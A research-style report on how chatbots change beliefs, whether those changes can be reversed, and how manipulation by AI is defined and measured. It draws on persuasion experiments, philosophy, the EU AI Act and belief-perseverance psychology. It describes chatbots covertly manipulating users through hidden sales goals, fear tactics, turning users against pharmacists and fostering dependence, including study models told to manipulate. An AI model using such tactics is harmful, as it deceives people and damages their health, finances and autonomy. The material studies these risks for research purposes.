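# Detecting irreversible belief change and manipulation in persuasive AI systems

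## Background: how chatbots change beliefs and what it means to undo a change

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People use them mostly for information and practical advice, and a growing number of experiments show that a single conversation can change what a person believes about a policy, a vaccine or a conspiracy theory. The change can make the person's beliefs more or less accurate. In this report, persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning, though there are competing definitions.

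Most research on how chatbots change beliefs measures how far a belief moves, and much less of it measures whether the belief can move back. Psychologists who study belief revision test this by inducing a belief, withdrawing or rebutting the grounds for it, and measuring how much of the belief remains. The same procedure might distinguish changes that a chatbot's user can undo from lock-in, where a change persists even though its grounds are gone and good contrary evidence is available. Researchers have not settled on a standard test of this kind for AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

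### The basic experiment

In the usual experiment, a participant rates her agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanges messages with a chatbot that researchers have told to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind so far, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each conversation lasted two to ten turns. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the average final rating of people the chatbot had tried to persuade with that of a control group who had no such conversation. If the first group averages 62 and the second 52, the effect is 10 points.

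The control group is needed because ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's arguments. People answer a question differently the second time, and using a chatbot may itself change some opinions. Half of the twelve topics in *DeliberationBench* (2026) concerned relations between people and chatbots, so to account for this second effect, a quarter of its participants chatted with the model about travel instead. Researchers assign participants to groups at random so that the groups start out alike. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) divided 1,500 people among three groups, whose average starting attitudes were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3, differences that chance easily produces.

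Three terms recur in the results. A percentage point is one step on the 0–100 scale, so an effect of 10 points means that the average rating ended 10 steps higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides. A standardised effect is the change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings are spread, so researchers can use it to compare studies with different scales. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect if researchers repeated the study many times.

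Similar changes in belief can produce very different standardised effects. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot gave believers in conspiracy theories relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade. Belief fell by 11.6 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 15.3), a standardised effect of 0.57. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, report a nearly identical fall of 12.1 points in one experiment, but a standardised effect of 1.06. Each participant in that experiment had named a theory they were unsure about, so the starting ratings were close together near the middle of the scale. Dividing the change by this small spread produced a large standardised effect. Raw points are easier to follow when studying whether a change has been undone, because they can be compared directly with a person's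 starting rating.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of current AI systems with skilled human persuaders. It appeared in June 2026, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), the University of Oxford and other institutions. The study analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. It compared frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with four groups of humans: ordinary members of the public, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championship level, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The human persuaders could earn cash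 bonuses of up to £1,000. Nobody told the participants whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

Conversations in the first three experiments were about one of ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. Across the first two experiments, the models moved attitudes by 13.9 points relative to a control group who discussed a non-political topic with an AI. The elite debaters moved attitudes 6.0 points less than the models did. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the models did. Among participants who began opposed to the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

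The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI probably had the advantage because it made more factual claims. Coaching narrowed the debaters' deficit to 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which made it about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at detecting false claims, as the share of false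 claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Someone who cannot tell during a conversation which claims are false will have trouble knowing later which of her beliefs to reconsider.

Several writers doubt that results like these carry over to ordinary life. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places AI persuasion, in a broad sense, somewhere between the median person and the median professional, and objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects ought to be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that the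 hard part is getting a person's attention. These are good reasons not to forecast election effects from laboratory results, but they apply less to someone who has already asked a chatbot for advice and is reading the answer.

### Four things that could happen to a changed belief

Suppose such a person, Ruth, takes tablets for high blood pressure. A health chatbot persuades her that her body will get used to them and they will stop working unless she leaves them off for one week in every month. The claim is false. Before the conversation she would have rated her belief in it at 20 out of 100, and afterwards she rates it at 60. Shifts this large are uncommon but do occur. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 7% of participants moved at least 40 points when a chatbot argued in favour of a conspiracy theory. Ruth does not know that the company behind the chatbot sells a herbal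 remedy for the week off and has instructed the model to create demand for it.

Perhaps Ruth does not return to the subject, and three months later her rating has drifted down to 30. The persistence of a change is how much of it remains after a delay when nobody has tried to undo it. Researchers measure it by asking both the persuaded group and the control group again, because opinions also drift without persuasion. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to their participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to tell apart from zero. The follow-up was not preregistered, but the decay is too steep for that to matter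 much. An average effect of 1.9 points could mean that everyone kept a trace of the change or that a small minority kept nearly all of theirs. Fading also does not reverse what happened in the meantime, which in Ruth's case is three weeks without her tablets.

Or the app may show Ruth a notice that the advice about monthly breaks was wrong and should be disregarded. This is a retraction, a statement that withdraws earlier information without offering evidence for the opposite view. A retraction test changes a belief, withdraws the grounds for it and measures how much of the change remains. If Ruth goes back to 20, the change has been undone. If she stops at 45, much of it has persisted without the only claim that supported it. Psychologists have often found that ordinary misinformation continues to shape people's inferences after it is retracted, even when they remember the retraction. They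 call this the continued influence effect.

An experiment in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) comes close to Ruth's situation. A friendly chatbot called Drew made small talk with 120 people and then slipped in a common health misconception, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from Drew, a web page or a second chatbot presented as an expert, and all three reduced belief in the misconception about equally. But participants first rated their belief after Drew had made the false statement. Many people already believe the claim about spinach, so the study cannot show whether the corrections returned participants to their original level of belief. The corrections also included evidence, rather than only retracting the claim.

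In a third version of the story, Ruth hears the opposing case from her pharmacist, who explains how the tablets work, what happens to blood pressure in a week without them, and why doctors advise against stopping and starting. A rebuttal is new evidence or argument against the induced belief, and a reversal test measures how far and how easily a rebuttal moves the belief back. (The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord used the name "reversal test" for a different idea, a thought experiment for exposing status quo bias, which is the preference for leaving things as they are.) A reversal test is easier to pass than a retraction test, since a strong enough argument can push Ruth down to 10 regardless of what the chatbot did to her. It would be more worrying if she stayed near 60 after both the notice and the pharmacist's explanation, because her belief would then fit the description of lock-in.

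Finally, Ruth may read in a newspaper that the company behind the chatbot sells the remedy. The article doesn't discuss blood pressure, so it gives her no direct reason to think the claim untrue, but she learns from it who was speaking to her and why. A disclosure test gives people who already hold a belief this kind of information about how they came to have it, and measures whether they keep it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group read about the chatbot's specific motives before the conversation began. A warning beforehand can show whether people resist an influence they know is coming, but not whether they would give up a belief they already hold.

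### Reversed by a researcher, undone by the user

In two of these stories, someone who knows the belief is false helps Ruth. Experiments that reverse a belief nearly always provide such a person. In a study by Costello and colleagues, one participant's rating of the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after a chatbot argued for it, then fell to 10 after a corrective conversation. On average, participants also ended below their starting point. This is encouraging, but the researchers told participants straight away that the chatbot had misled them, and a second AI conversation then rebutted the first one's false claims. Whoever wrote the correction knew that something had gone wrong and had the transcript.

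Users at home have none of this, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for a wrong one. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people learned quickly, and came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the one that was always right. Jones and colleagues conclude that the assistant's record made no difference to persuasion in that case. The questions were hard and participants weren't allowed to look anything up, whereas Ruth can read the leaflet in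 the box, but nothing in the conversation gave her a reason to.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot lowered people's belief in false claims but did not lastingly improve their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

Showing that a researcher can reverse a belief therefore does not show that the user can undo it unaided. To test that, a researcher could leave Ruth alone with her leaflet, her pharmacist's telephone number and a search engine, and record whether she ever checks what the chatbot told her. A follow-up survey after some months comes closest to this test, because participants have had time to look things up. But unless the survey also asks what they did, a rating that has fallen from 60 to 30 could mean either that Ruth found out the truth or that she forgot what the chatbot said.

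## What counts as manipulation, and whether irreversibility is a sign of it

The health chatbot may have manipulated Ruth even if a correction brings her belief about her tablets back to 20. If her belief stays near 60, the cause may be something other than manipulation, such as a neighbour who recommends monthly breaks. A researcher has to define manipulation before interpreting either result, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition.

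Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, begins by broadly describing manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. Honest advice can do that too, so a definition also has to include what distinguishes manipulation. This is hard because the usual examples vary widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips, peer pressure, constant nagging, threats to sulk, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's.

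### Four definitions and a hard case

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of somebody who mentions real crashes to keep another person off a plane to show that manipulation can work through true statements. In a more detailed version of this case, a travel company earns more from rail tickets than from flights. A banner above its chatbot tells customers this and says that the chatbot will try to sell them a train journey. When Tomas asks about flying to Edinburgh, the chatbot truthfully describes several recent plane crashes in vivid detail. Tomas knows that flying is very safe, but he feels frightened and buys a train ticket.

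Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The secrecy matters because people cannot consent to an influence they do not notice, and may fail to resist it. AI researchers often adopt this view. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. The definition suits experiments because a researcher can give a model a secret goal and be certain it has one.

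Ruth's chatbot clearly manipulated her under this definition, but Tomas's did not, because he knew what the company wanted. A defender of the definition could answer that Tomas still didn't know the chatbot had picked the crash reports for their effect on his nerves. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, users may also not know how a system makes decisions, how its developer trained it, or even that it is operating, and it is unclear which kinds of ignorance matter. If any of them is enough, almost everything a chatbot does is covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. Nagging, for example, can be manipulative even though everyone notices it.

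Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Tomas fits neither description well, because he never agreed to be frightened but could still have bought the plane ticket.

Robert Noggle's own definition concerns the state of mind the manipulator is trying to produce, such as a false belief, an excessive fear or a misplaced desire. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centred because it judges that state of mind by the manipulator's own standards. Someone who sincerely thinks flying is deadly and frightens a friend into taking the train is mistaken but not manipulative. The banner makes no difference on this account. If the company tries to produce a fear in Tomas that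 it thinks is excessive, it is manipulating him, even though it does so openly.

The account is harder to apply when no human chose the tactic. Suppose the company rewarded the model for selling rail tickets, and the model learned during training that crash reports increase sales. Nobody at the company considered how frightened Tomas should be, and the model probably has no standards of its own to violate. The account also faces counterexamples involving humans. *Interpersonal Manipulation* acknowledges that it avoids serious problems with definitions based on hidden influence, lost autonomy or bypassed rationality, but still rejects it.

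Carroll and colleagues wrote about this kind of unplanned manipulation. They describe four features that a definition might use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) but do not offer a single definition.

A system has an incentive to change a belief if doing so increases its reward during training. In a diagram of causes and effects, the incentive exists if a path runs from the system's action to its reward through the user's belief. For Tomas, the path runs from the crash reports to his fear, then to the ticket, and then to the reward. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but one promising method is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.

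Harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so Tomas may not have been harmed if he enjoyed the train. His case combines a clear incentive with uncertain intent, little covertness and little harm. That description can help an engineer look for the source of the behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot manipulated him.

A test that tries to undo a change needs a baseline, and the person's state before the conversation may be the wrong one. Carroll and colleagues argue that people change without manipulation too, and that many changes are good for them. Someone who reads the news, for example, should end up with different beliefs. So the right target for Ruth is whatever she would now believe if the chatbot had not misled her, which may not be her original 20. Researchers can estimate this on average with a control group, but they must first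 decide what that group should do instead of talking to the misleading chatbot. Using a search engine and asking an honest chatbot are different baselines.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, Google DeepMind researchers El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish between harms from the process of persuasion and harms from its outcome. They count an AI's output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This degradation is a process harm, and they hold that all manipulation involves it. An outcome harm is a bad consequence of persuasion, and it can occur even when the persuasion is fair. In one of their examples, someone has good reasons to persuade a carer to give a child a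 nutritious meal, but neither adult knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

Under this definition, the travel chatbot manipulated Tomas if it exploited the common tendency to overestimate vivid dangers, even though nothing bad came of it. But air crashes are also relevant to a decision about flying. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They describe a fitness coach who cites real evidence about exercise and also shames a client about his body.

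They also borrow a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby that matters for reversal tests. Manipulation can bypass reason by working outside a person's awareness, or it can counter reason by stirring an emotion that the person is fully aware of and that pulls against their considered judgement. Tomas's fear is an example of the second kind.

### Manipulation in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act sets a high threshold for prohibiting manipulative AI systems. The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. Someone must then take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause "significant harm" to that person or to others, or be likely to cause it. El-Sayed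 and colleagues quote the 2023 draft, which has the same structure as the text adopted in 2024, though the adopted text says "reasonably likely". A separate prohibition, with the same threshold of harm, covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

Ruth has a plausible case under these rules, because the chatbot deceived her and she stopped taking medicine she needed. Tomas does not, because an unnecessary train journey is not a significant harm. Someone whom a chatbot permanently convinces that the moon landings were fake has no case either, if he never acts on the belief. How long a belief lasts does not determine whether Article 5 applies, and even a belief held for an afternoon can fall under it if the person does something disastrous in that time.

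*Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "purposefully" the way Carroll and colleagues interpret intent. The word would then cover a system that manipulates systematically to reach some outcome, but not one that manipulates by chance.

Article 5 does not mention reversibility. The Act's criteria for adding uses of AI to the list of high-risk systems include how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, but this criterion concerns what a system does to someone, such as refusing a loan, and not whether a person can recover from a belief. In principle, a regulator could treat harm under Article 5 as more serious when a belief resists correction, because the resulting behaviour lasts longer. That resistance would help show that the harm was significant, but not that the system had used a manipulative technique.

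### Manipulative tactics and belief change

Before releasing a model, a developer can observe how it behaves but not how it affects millions of users. Two studies suggest that counting the model's manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring those effects. It would be an easy substitute if the tactics reliably changed beliefs.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief or preference before and after exchanging at least five rounds of messages with the model. They could then act on their view, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. Some of the results had already appeared in Google's safety documents for the model.

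The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in all of these conversations. In one version, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and attacks on outsiders. In the other, they suggested no tactics and told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI. The cards were also meant to persuade, so the study measures the model's effect relative to the cards rather than its whole effect.

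Another language model, which the researchers had checked against human judgements, searched the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative tactic. It found at least one in 30.3% of the persuading model's replies when that model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. In the policy studies, both versions were more effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to sign petitions, but the differences between the two versions were too small to distinguish from chance.

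Results in the other subject areas were more mixed. In finance, instructing the model to manipulate made it better at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing beliefs or getting people to invest their bonus. In health, the manipulative version reversed more beliefs than the other version. Akbulut and colleagues conclude only that the frequency of manipulative tactics does not consistently predict success.

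They also compared individual tactics in the policy conversations. People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it spoke badly of other people or encouraged doubt about the participant's surroundings. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations, so fear may put people off, or the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

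The second study, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), looked at everyday advice. The researchers asked 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to discuss a practical question with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The questions included whether to start investing and what to do about loneliness. In four of the six conditions of the study, whose framework and dataset are called PUPPET, the researchers gave the model a hidden incentive. A harmful incentive might be to make the user emotionally dependent on AI, and a prosocial one to encourage the user's independence. Some models also received a profile of the user.

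Participants' ratings rose or fell by about 16 points on average. This figure ignores direction and includes people who talked to a model without a hidden incentive, so it is not comparable with the 7- or 14-point effects in the political persuasion experiments. The median change was close to zero when rises were counted as positive and falls as negative.

Shen and colleagues then scored every conversation with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging the ethics of persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had practically no correlation with the size of the belief change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the model had been, had a weak correlation of 0.14. However, the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a hidden harmful incentive. Sahand Sabour and colleagues similarly found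 in an earlier experiment, which Shen and colleagues cite, that a covert goal alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies.

The near-zero correlations probably understate how closely tactics and belief change are related. Manipulation is hard to label, and when two trained people labelled individual messages in the PUPPET conversations, they chose the same tactic for only 55% of them. Noisy labels push any correlation towards zero. Counting changes in both directions also mixes successful manipulation with attempts that backfired. When four language models read the conversations and predicted the new ratings, their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. The text evidently contains information about how far a belief will move, and the existing tactic detectors miss most of it.

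Neither study tested whether the changes could be undone. Akbulut and colleagues ended with a debriefing that included a video and a compulsory comprehension quiz, but they recorded beliefs only before it. Shen and colleagues revealed the hidden incentive and asked participants whether it was morally wrong, but did not ask them to rate the belief again. Another belief rating at that point would have made the PUPPET study a disclosure test.

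### The argument from bypassed reasoning

If counting tactics doesn't reveal which beliefs a chatbot has manipulated, perhaps a belief's resistance to correction does. The reasoning behind this idea goes as follows:

1. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning.
2. A belief that someone acquires this way does not rest on reasons.
3. A belief that does not rest on reasons will not respond to reasons.
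4. Retractions and rebuttals work by giving people reasons, so a manipulated belief will survive them.

Every step of the argument has exceptions, some common. It is still attractive because it connects a philosophical account of why manipulation is wrong to something researchers can measure.

Deception, which most of these definitions treat as a form of manipulation, usually depends on the victim's reasoning. Ruth accepted that her body would get used to the tablets, inferred that a break would restore their effect, and planned her month accordingly. Her inference was reasonable, and the deception would have failed if she had been unable to draw it. Tomas's reasoning was not bypassed either, since he knew his fear conflicted with his beliefs about air travel.

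Defining "bypass" broadly enough to include giving someone false information could save the first premise, but it would make the second one false, because Ruth's belief does rest on a reason, even though that reason is false. A retraction should be best at removing beliefs of this kind.

The third premise is mistaken because how a belief began is different from what keeps it in place. A pre-ticked box on a form can commit someone to a subscription without her thinking about it, but she can untick it as soon as she notices. A man may choose a bank because its advertisement used a song from his childhood, and leave when he sees its fees. Conversely, someone can reach a view through careful argument, defend it in public for years, and become unable to give it up. A manipulated person may also find reasons for the belief afterwards. If Ruth happens to feel better during her first week without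 tablets, she will have what looks like evidence of her own, and she will still have it if the chatbot's claim is withdrawn.

Finally, a correction may have no false statement to retract, or may fail for reasons unrelated to manipulation. The travel chatbot told Tomas only true things, and a rebuttal with accident statistics would tell him what he already knows. His stated belief about the safety of flying may never have changed, so a researcher would have to measure his fear or offer him another choice of tickets. When there is a false statement, the continued influence effect can weaken the retraction, and people may have good reason to distrust whoever issues it.

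Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that manipulated beliefs survive correction. A test for manipulation requires the converse, that beliefs which survive correction are manipulated. Suppose chatbots have changed 100 beliefs, 10 through manipulation and 90 through fair persuasion, and that 60% of the manipulated beliefs resist correction, compared with 30% of the others. Then 6 manipulated beliefs and 27 fairly acquired ones will resist. Manipulation doubles the chance of resistance in this invented example, but fewer than one in five of the resistant beliefs came from it. The same problem will arise whenever fair persuasion is much more common than manipulation.

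### Four cases

An influence can be fair even if the belief it produces is hard to reverse. Suppose Ruth's pharmacist convinces her to take her tablets every day by explaining how they work and describing several trials. Ruth later hears that one of the trials contained an error, and her confidence hardly changes. A retraction test would show that most of the influence remained, which is reasonable because she has other good reasons for her belief. To remove all the grounds for it, a researcher would have to deceive her by saying that sound evidence was false. Some conversations that correct conspiracy beliefs also have lasting effects, which is usually what people want from them.

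In the original story, Ruth's rating might return to 20 as soon as she reads the app's notice that the advice was wrong. The chatbot would still have deceived her for profit, and for a time she would have based decisions about her health on a lie. If complete recovery meant that no manipulation had occurred, a company could tell its customers any lie without manipulating them, provided that a later correction fully reversed the effect on their beliefs.

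In a scam, the victim's false belief may be easy to reverse even when its consequences are not. Suppose a chatbot posing as Ruth's bank warns her that thieves have access to her account, and she transfers her savings to a new one. When the real bank calls that evening, she stops believing the story within a minute, but the money is gone. Shen and colleagues include the reversibility of the action among the conditions that affect how wrong manipulation is, along with the user's vulnerability and the imbalance of power. They use other features, such as hiddenness and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, to decide whether manipulation has occurred.

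In the remaining case, the health chatbot also tells Ruth that pharmacists earn a commission on every packet and that doctors laugh at patients who ask about side effects. Neither the notice nor the pharmacist's explanation then has much effect, and she stays at 55. The manipulation contributes to her resistance by turning her against the people who could correct her. The tactics resemble two that Akbulut and colleagues associated with greater belief change, maligning others and encouraging doubt about one's surroundings. But a woman whose pharmacist once gave her the wrong medicine might be just as hard to convince without any manipulation.

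Whether a belief can be reversed is mainly evidence about the person's present situation. It indicates how much of the change still needs correcting and which kinds of correction might help. On its own, it is weak evidence about how the belief arose and no evidence about whether the person can recover money or health she has lost.

Comparing two groups can provide better evidence about the process. Researchers could bring both groups to the same level of belief in the same false claim, using a plain assertion for one group and the assertion plus attacks on pharmacists for the other, and then give both the same correction. If the second group recovered less, the attacks would be the likely reason, and the researchers would have shown that this tactic makes people less responsive to evidence. Because this finding would describe the tactic's average effect, researchers still could not deduce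 from Ruth's rating of 55 what the chatbot had said to her.

### Asking whether the person would have resisted

Philosophers who study autonomy have a different test, based on an attitude's history instead of its durability. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. He was writing mainly about desires, but the same test makes sense for beliefs.

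Christman's test gives more plausible answers than reversibility does in the four cases. Ruth presumably would not have objected to how her pharmacist convinced her, however lasting the result. She would have objected to the scam and to the chatbot's sales plan, even if one notice was enough to undo the plan's effect. The disclosure test is similar to Christman's, since it involves drawing a person's attention to the process and recording what she does with the belief. But the two tests can give different answers. Ruth might resent how the chatbot persuaded her and still keep the belief because she thinks she has found independent support for it.

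One objection to this test is that the influence may have shaped the judgement it relies on. For example, a companion chatbot that Ruth has talked to every evening for a year might have gradually taught her that people who question its motives are jealous of her friendship with it. If a researcher then shows her how the chatbot encouraged her dependence and she says she doesn't mind, her answer doesn't show whether she approves after honest reflection or whether the chatbot produced her approval too.

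Christman anticipated something like this and added that the lack of resistance must not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and that the reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. These conditions handle clear cases, such as a person who was drunk or exhausted at the time. They help less with Ruth's companion, because a researcher would already need to know whether a year of conversations had impaired her ability to reflect, which is much of what the test was supposed to find out.

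Carroll and colleagues discuss a practical version of the same question for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. After users have changed, a platform could ask them whether they approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues note that this idea is controversial because it assumes that the judgements of a person's earlier and later selves can be compared. The wording of the question can also affect the answers, since people tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests.

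Asking people for their preferences in advance avoids part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues give the example of asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and having the system take the answer into account. Ruth could have told the app at the start that she wanted information about her medicine and no attempts to sell her anything. A researcher could later judge the conversations against that request. But companies may not want to honour such preferences when they conflict with profit, and people can't state a preference about a form of influence they have never imagined.

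Researchers might also show the conversations to people who had never used the chatbot and ask whether they would have objected. The chatbot has not affected these people's judgement, but some of them may object to an influence that Ruth would have welcomed.

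## What psychology knows about beliefs that survive a retraction

Psychologists were studying retractions long before chatbots existed, partly because many of their own experiments involve deceiving people. Researchers should correct the deception before participants go home, and they usually do this in a debriefing. In the 1970s, some psychologists tested whether debriefings worked and found that people often still believed the false information after researchers told them it was made up.

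### Beliefs that outlived a debriefing

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with a total of 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants had to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity and empathy (described in Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980, *Perseverance of Social Theories*). The researchers told each participant that she had done well or badly, but they had assigned the scores at random in advance, and they said so in the debriefing.

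Participants understood and accepted the debriefing, which told them their scores were false. But the scores continued to affect how they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do at the task in future. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. In the second experiment, observers who watched each participant receive her score and overheard the debriefing also kept their impressions of her ability, so flattered or wounded pride cannot be the whole explanation.

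A fuller debriefing worked much better. In the standard version, which Ross and colleagues call an outcome debriefing, the researchers revealed only that the scores were false. In a process debriefing they also discussed perseverance, and this generally eliminated participants' false views of themselves. A belief that seems irreversible after an outcome debriefing could therefore still be reversed by a process debriefing.

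Beliefs about one's own abilities are a special case, because people can search a lifetime of memories for confirmation. Someone who has just been told she is insensitive can probably recall misreading a friend. Anderson and colleagues chose a subject that mattered much less to their participants, which was whether risk-takers make good firefighters.

In their first experiment, 60 Stanford students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including how each man chose between a risky and a cautious option in five dilemmas. For half the students, the successful firefighter preferred risks, and for the other half he avoided them. The students looked for a relationship between risk-taking and success and wrote a page explaining it. Two thirds of them then read a retraction that did not argue against either relationship. It said that the researchers had made up the evidence,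 had given other students evidence for the opposite relationship, and did not know which was true.

All the students then estimated how often excellent and poor firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. Without a debriefing, students who had read about a successful risk-taker expected excellent firefighters to choose it 41.8 percentage points more often than poor ones, while those who had read about a successful cautious firefighter expected excellent ones to choose it 10.9 points less often. The invented evidence had left the two groups 52.7 points apart. Among debriefed students, the gap was still 37.2 points, about 70% as large. Ten more students, who had read neither case, put the difference between excellent and poor firefighters at 19.4 points, and neither debriefed group returned to that figure.

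A second experiment, with six groups of ten students, tested whether writing the explanation mattered. The gap was 80.6 points among students who neither wrote an explanation nor received a debriefing. Among debriefed students, it was 36.0 points (45% of the gap without a debriefing) for those who had not written an explanation and 67.6 points (84%) for those who had. Percentages from groups this small are imprecise, but the effect of explaining was statistically significant on a combined measure of belief. No group wrote an explanation without also being debriefed, so explaining may have strengthened the belief at the start instead of making it harder to undo.

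When the researchers questioned the students afterwards, all of them could describe the debriefing accurately and none doubted it. But they thought it had little bearing on the real relationship, which now seemed obvious to them. One student, who had read about the successful risk-taker, warned the researchers that their experiment would fail because nobody could believe the opposite.

Anderson and colleagues admit that this is not always unreasonable, because even worthless evidence may lead someone to think of a real cause she had overlooked. But this is a weak defence of these students, because those in the other half of the experiment had found equally convincing reasons for the opposite conclusion, and everyone learned about that other group in the debriefing. Which reasons each student looked for had depended on chance. A careful reasoner would have noticed this and looked for reasons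 on the other side before answering.

### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, used a fictional event about which readers knew only what the researchers told them, whereas students can draw on general knowledge when they think about firefighters. Sixty-four students read 13 short reports about a warehouse fire. Two of the three groups read in the fifth report that a closet in the building contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, then read a correction saying the closet had been empty. One of these groups read the correction immediately after the claim, and the other read it seven reports later. The control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

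The students wrote down what they remembered, worked on something unrelated for ten minutes, and then answered questions. Ten of the questions required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. Students who had read the immediate correction gave an average of 4.0 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 3.5 for the delayed correction and 1.3 for the control group. More than 90% of each corrected group remembered the correction, and excluding the rest did not change the result.

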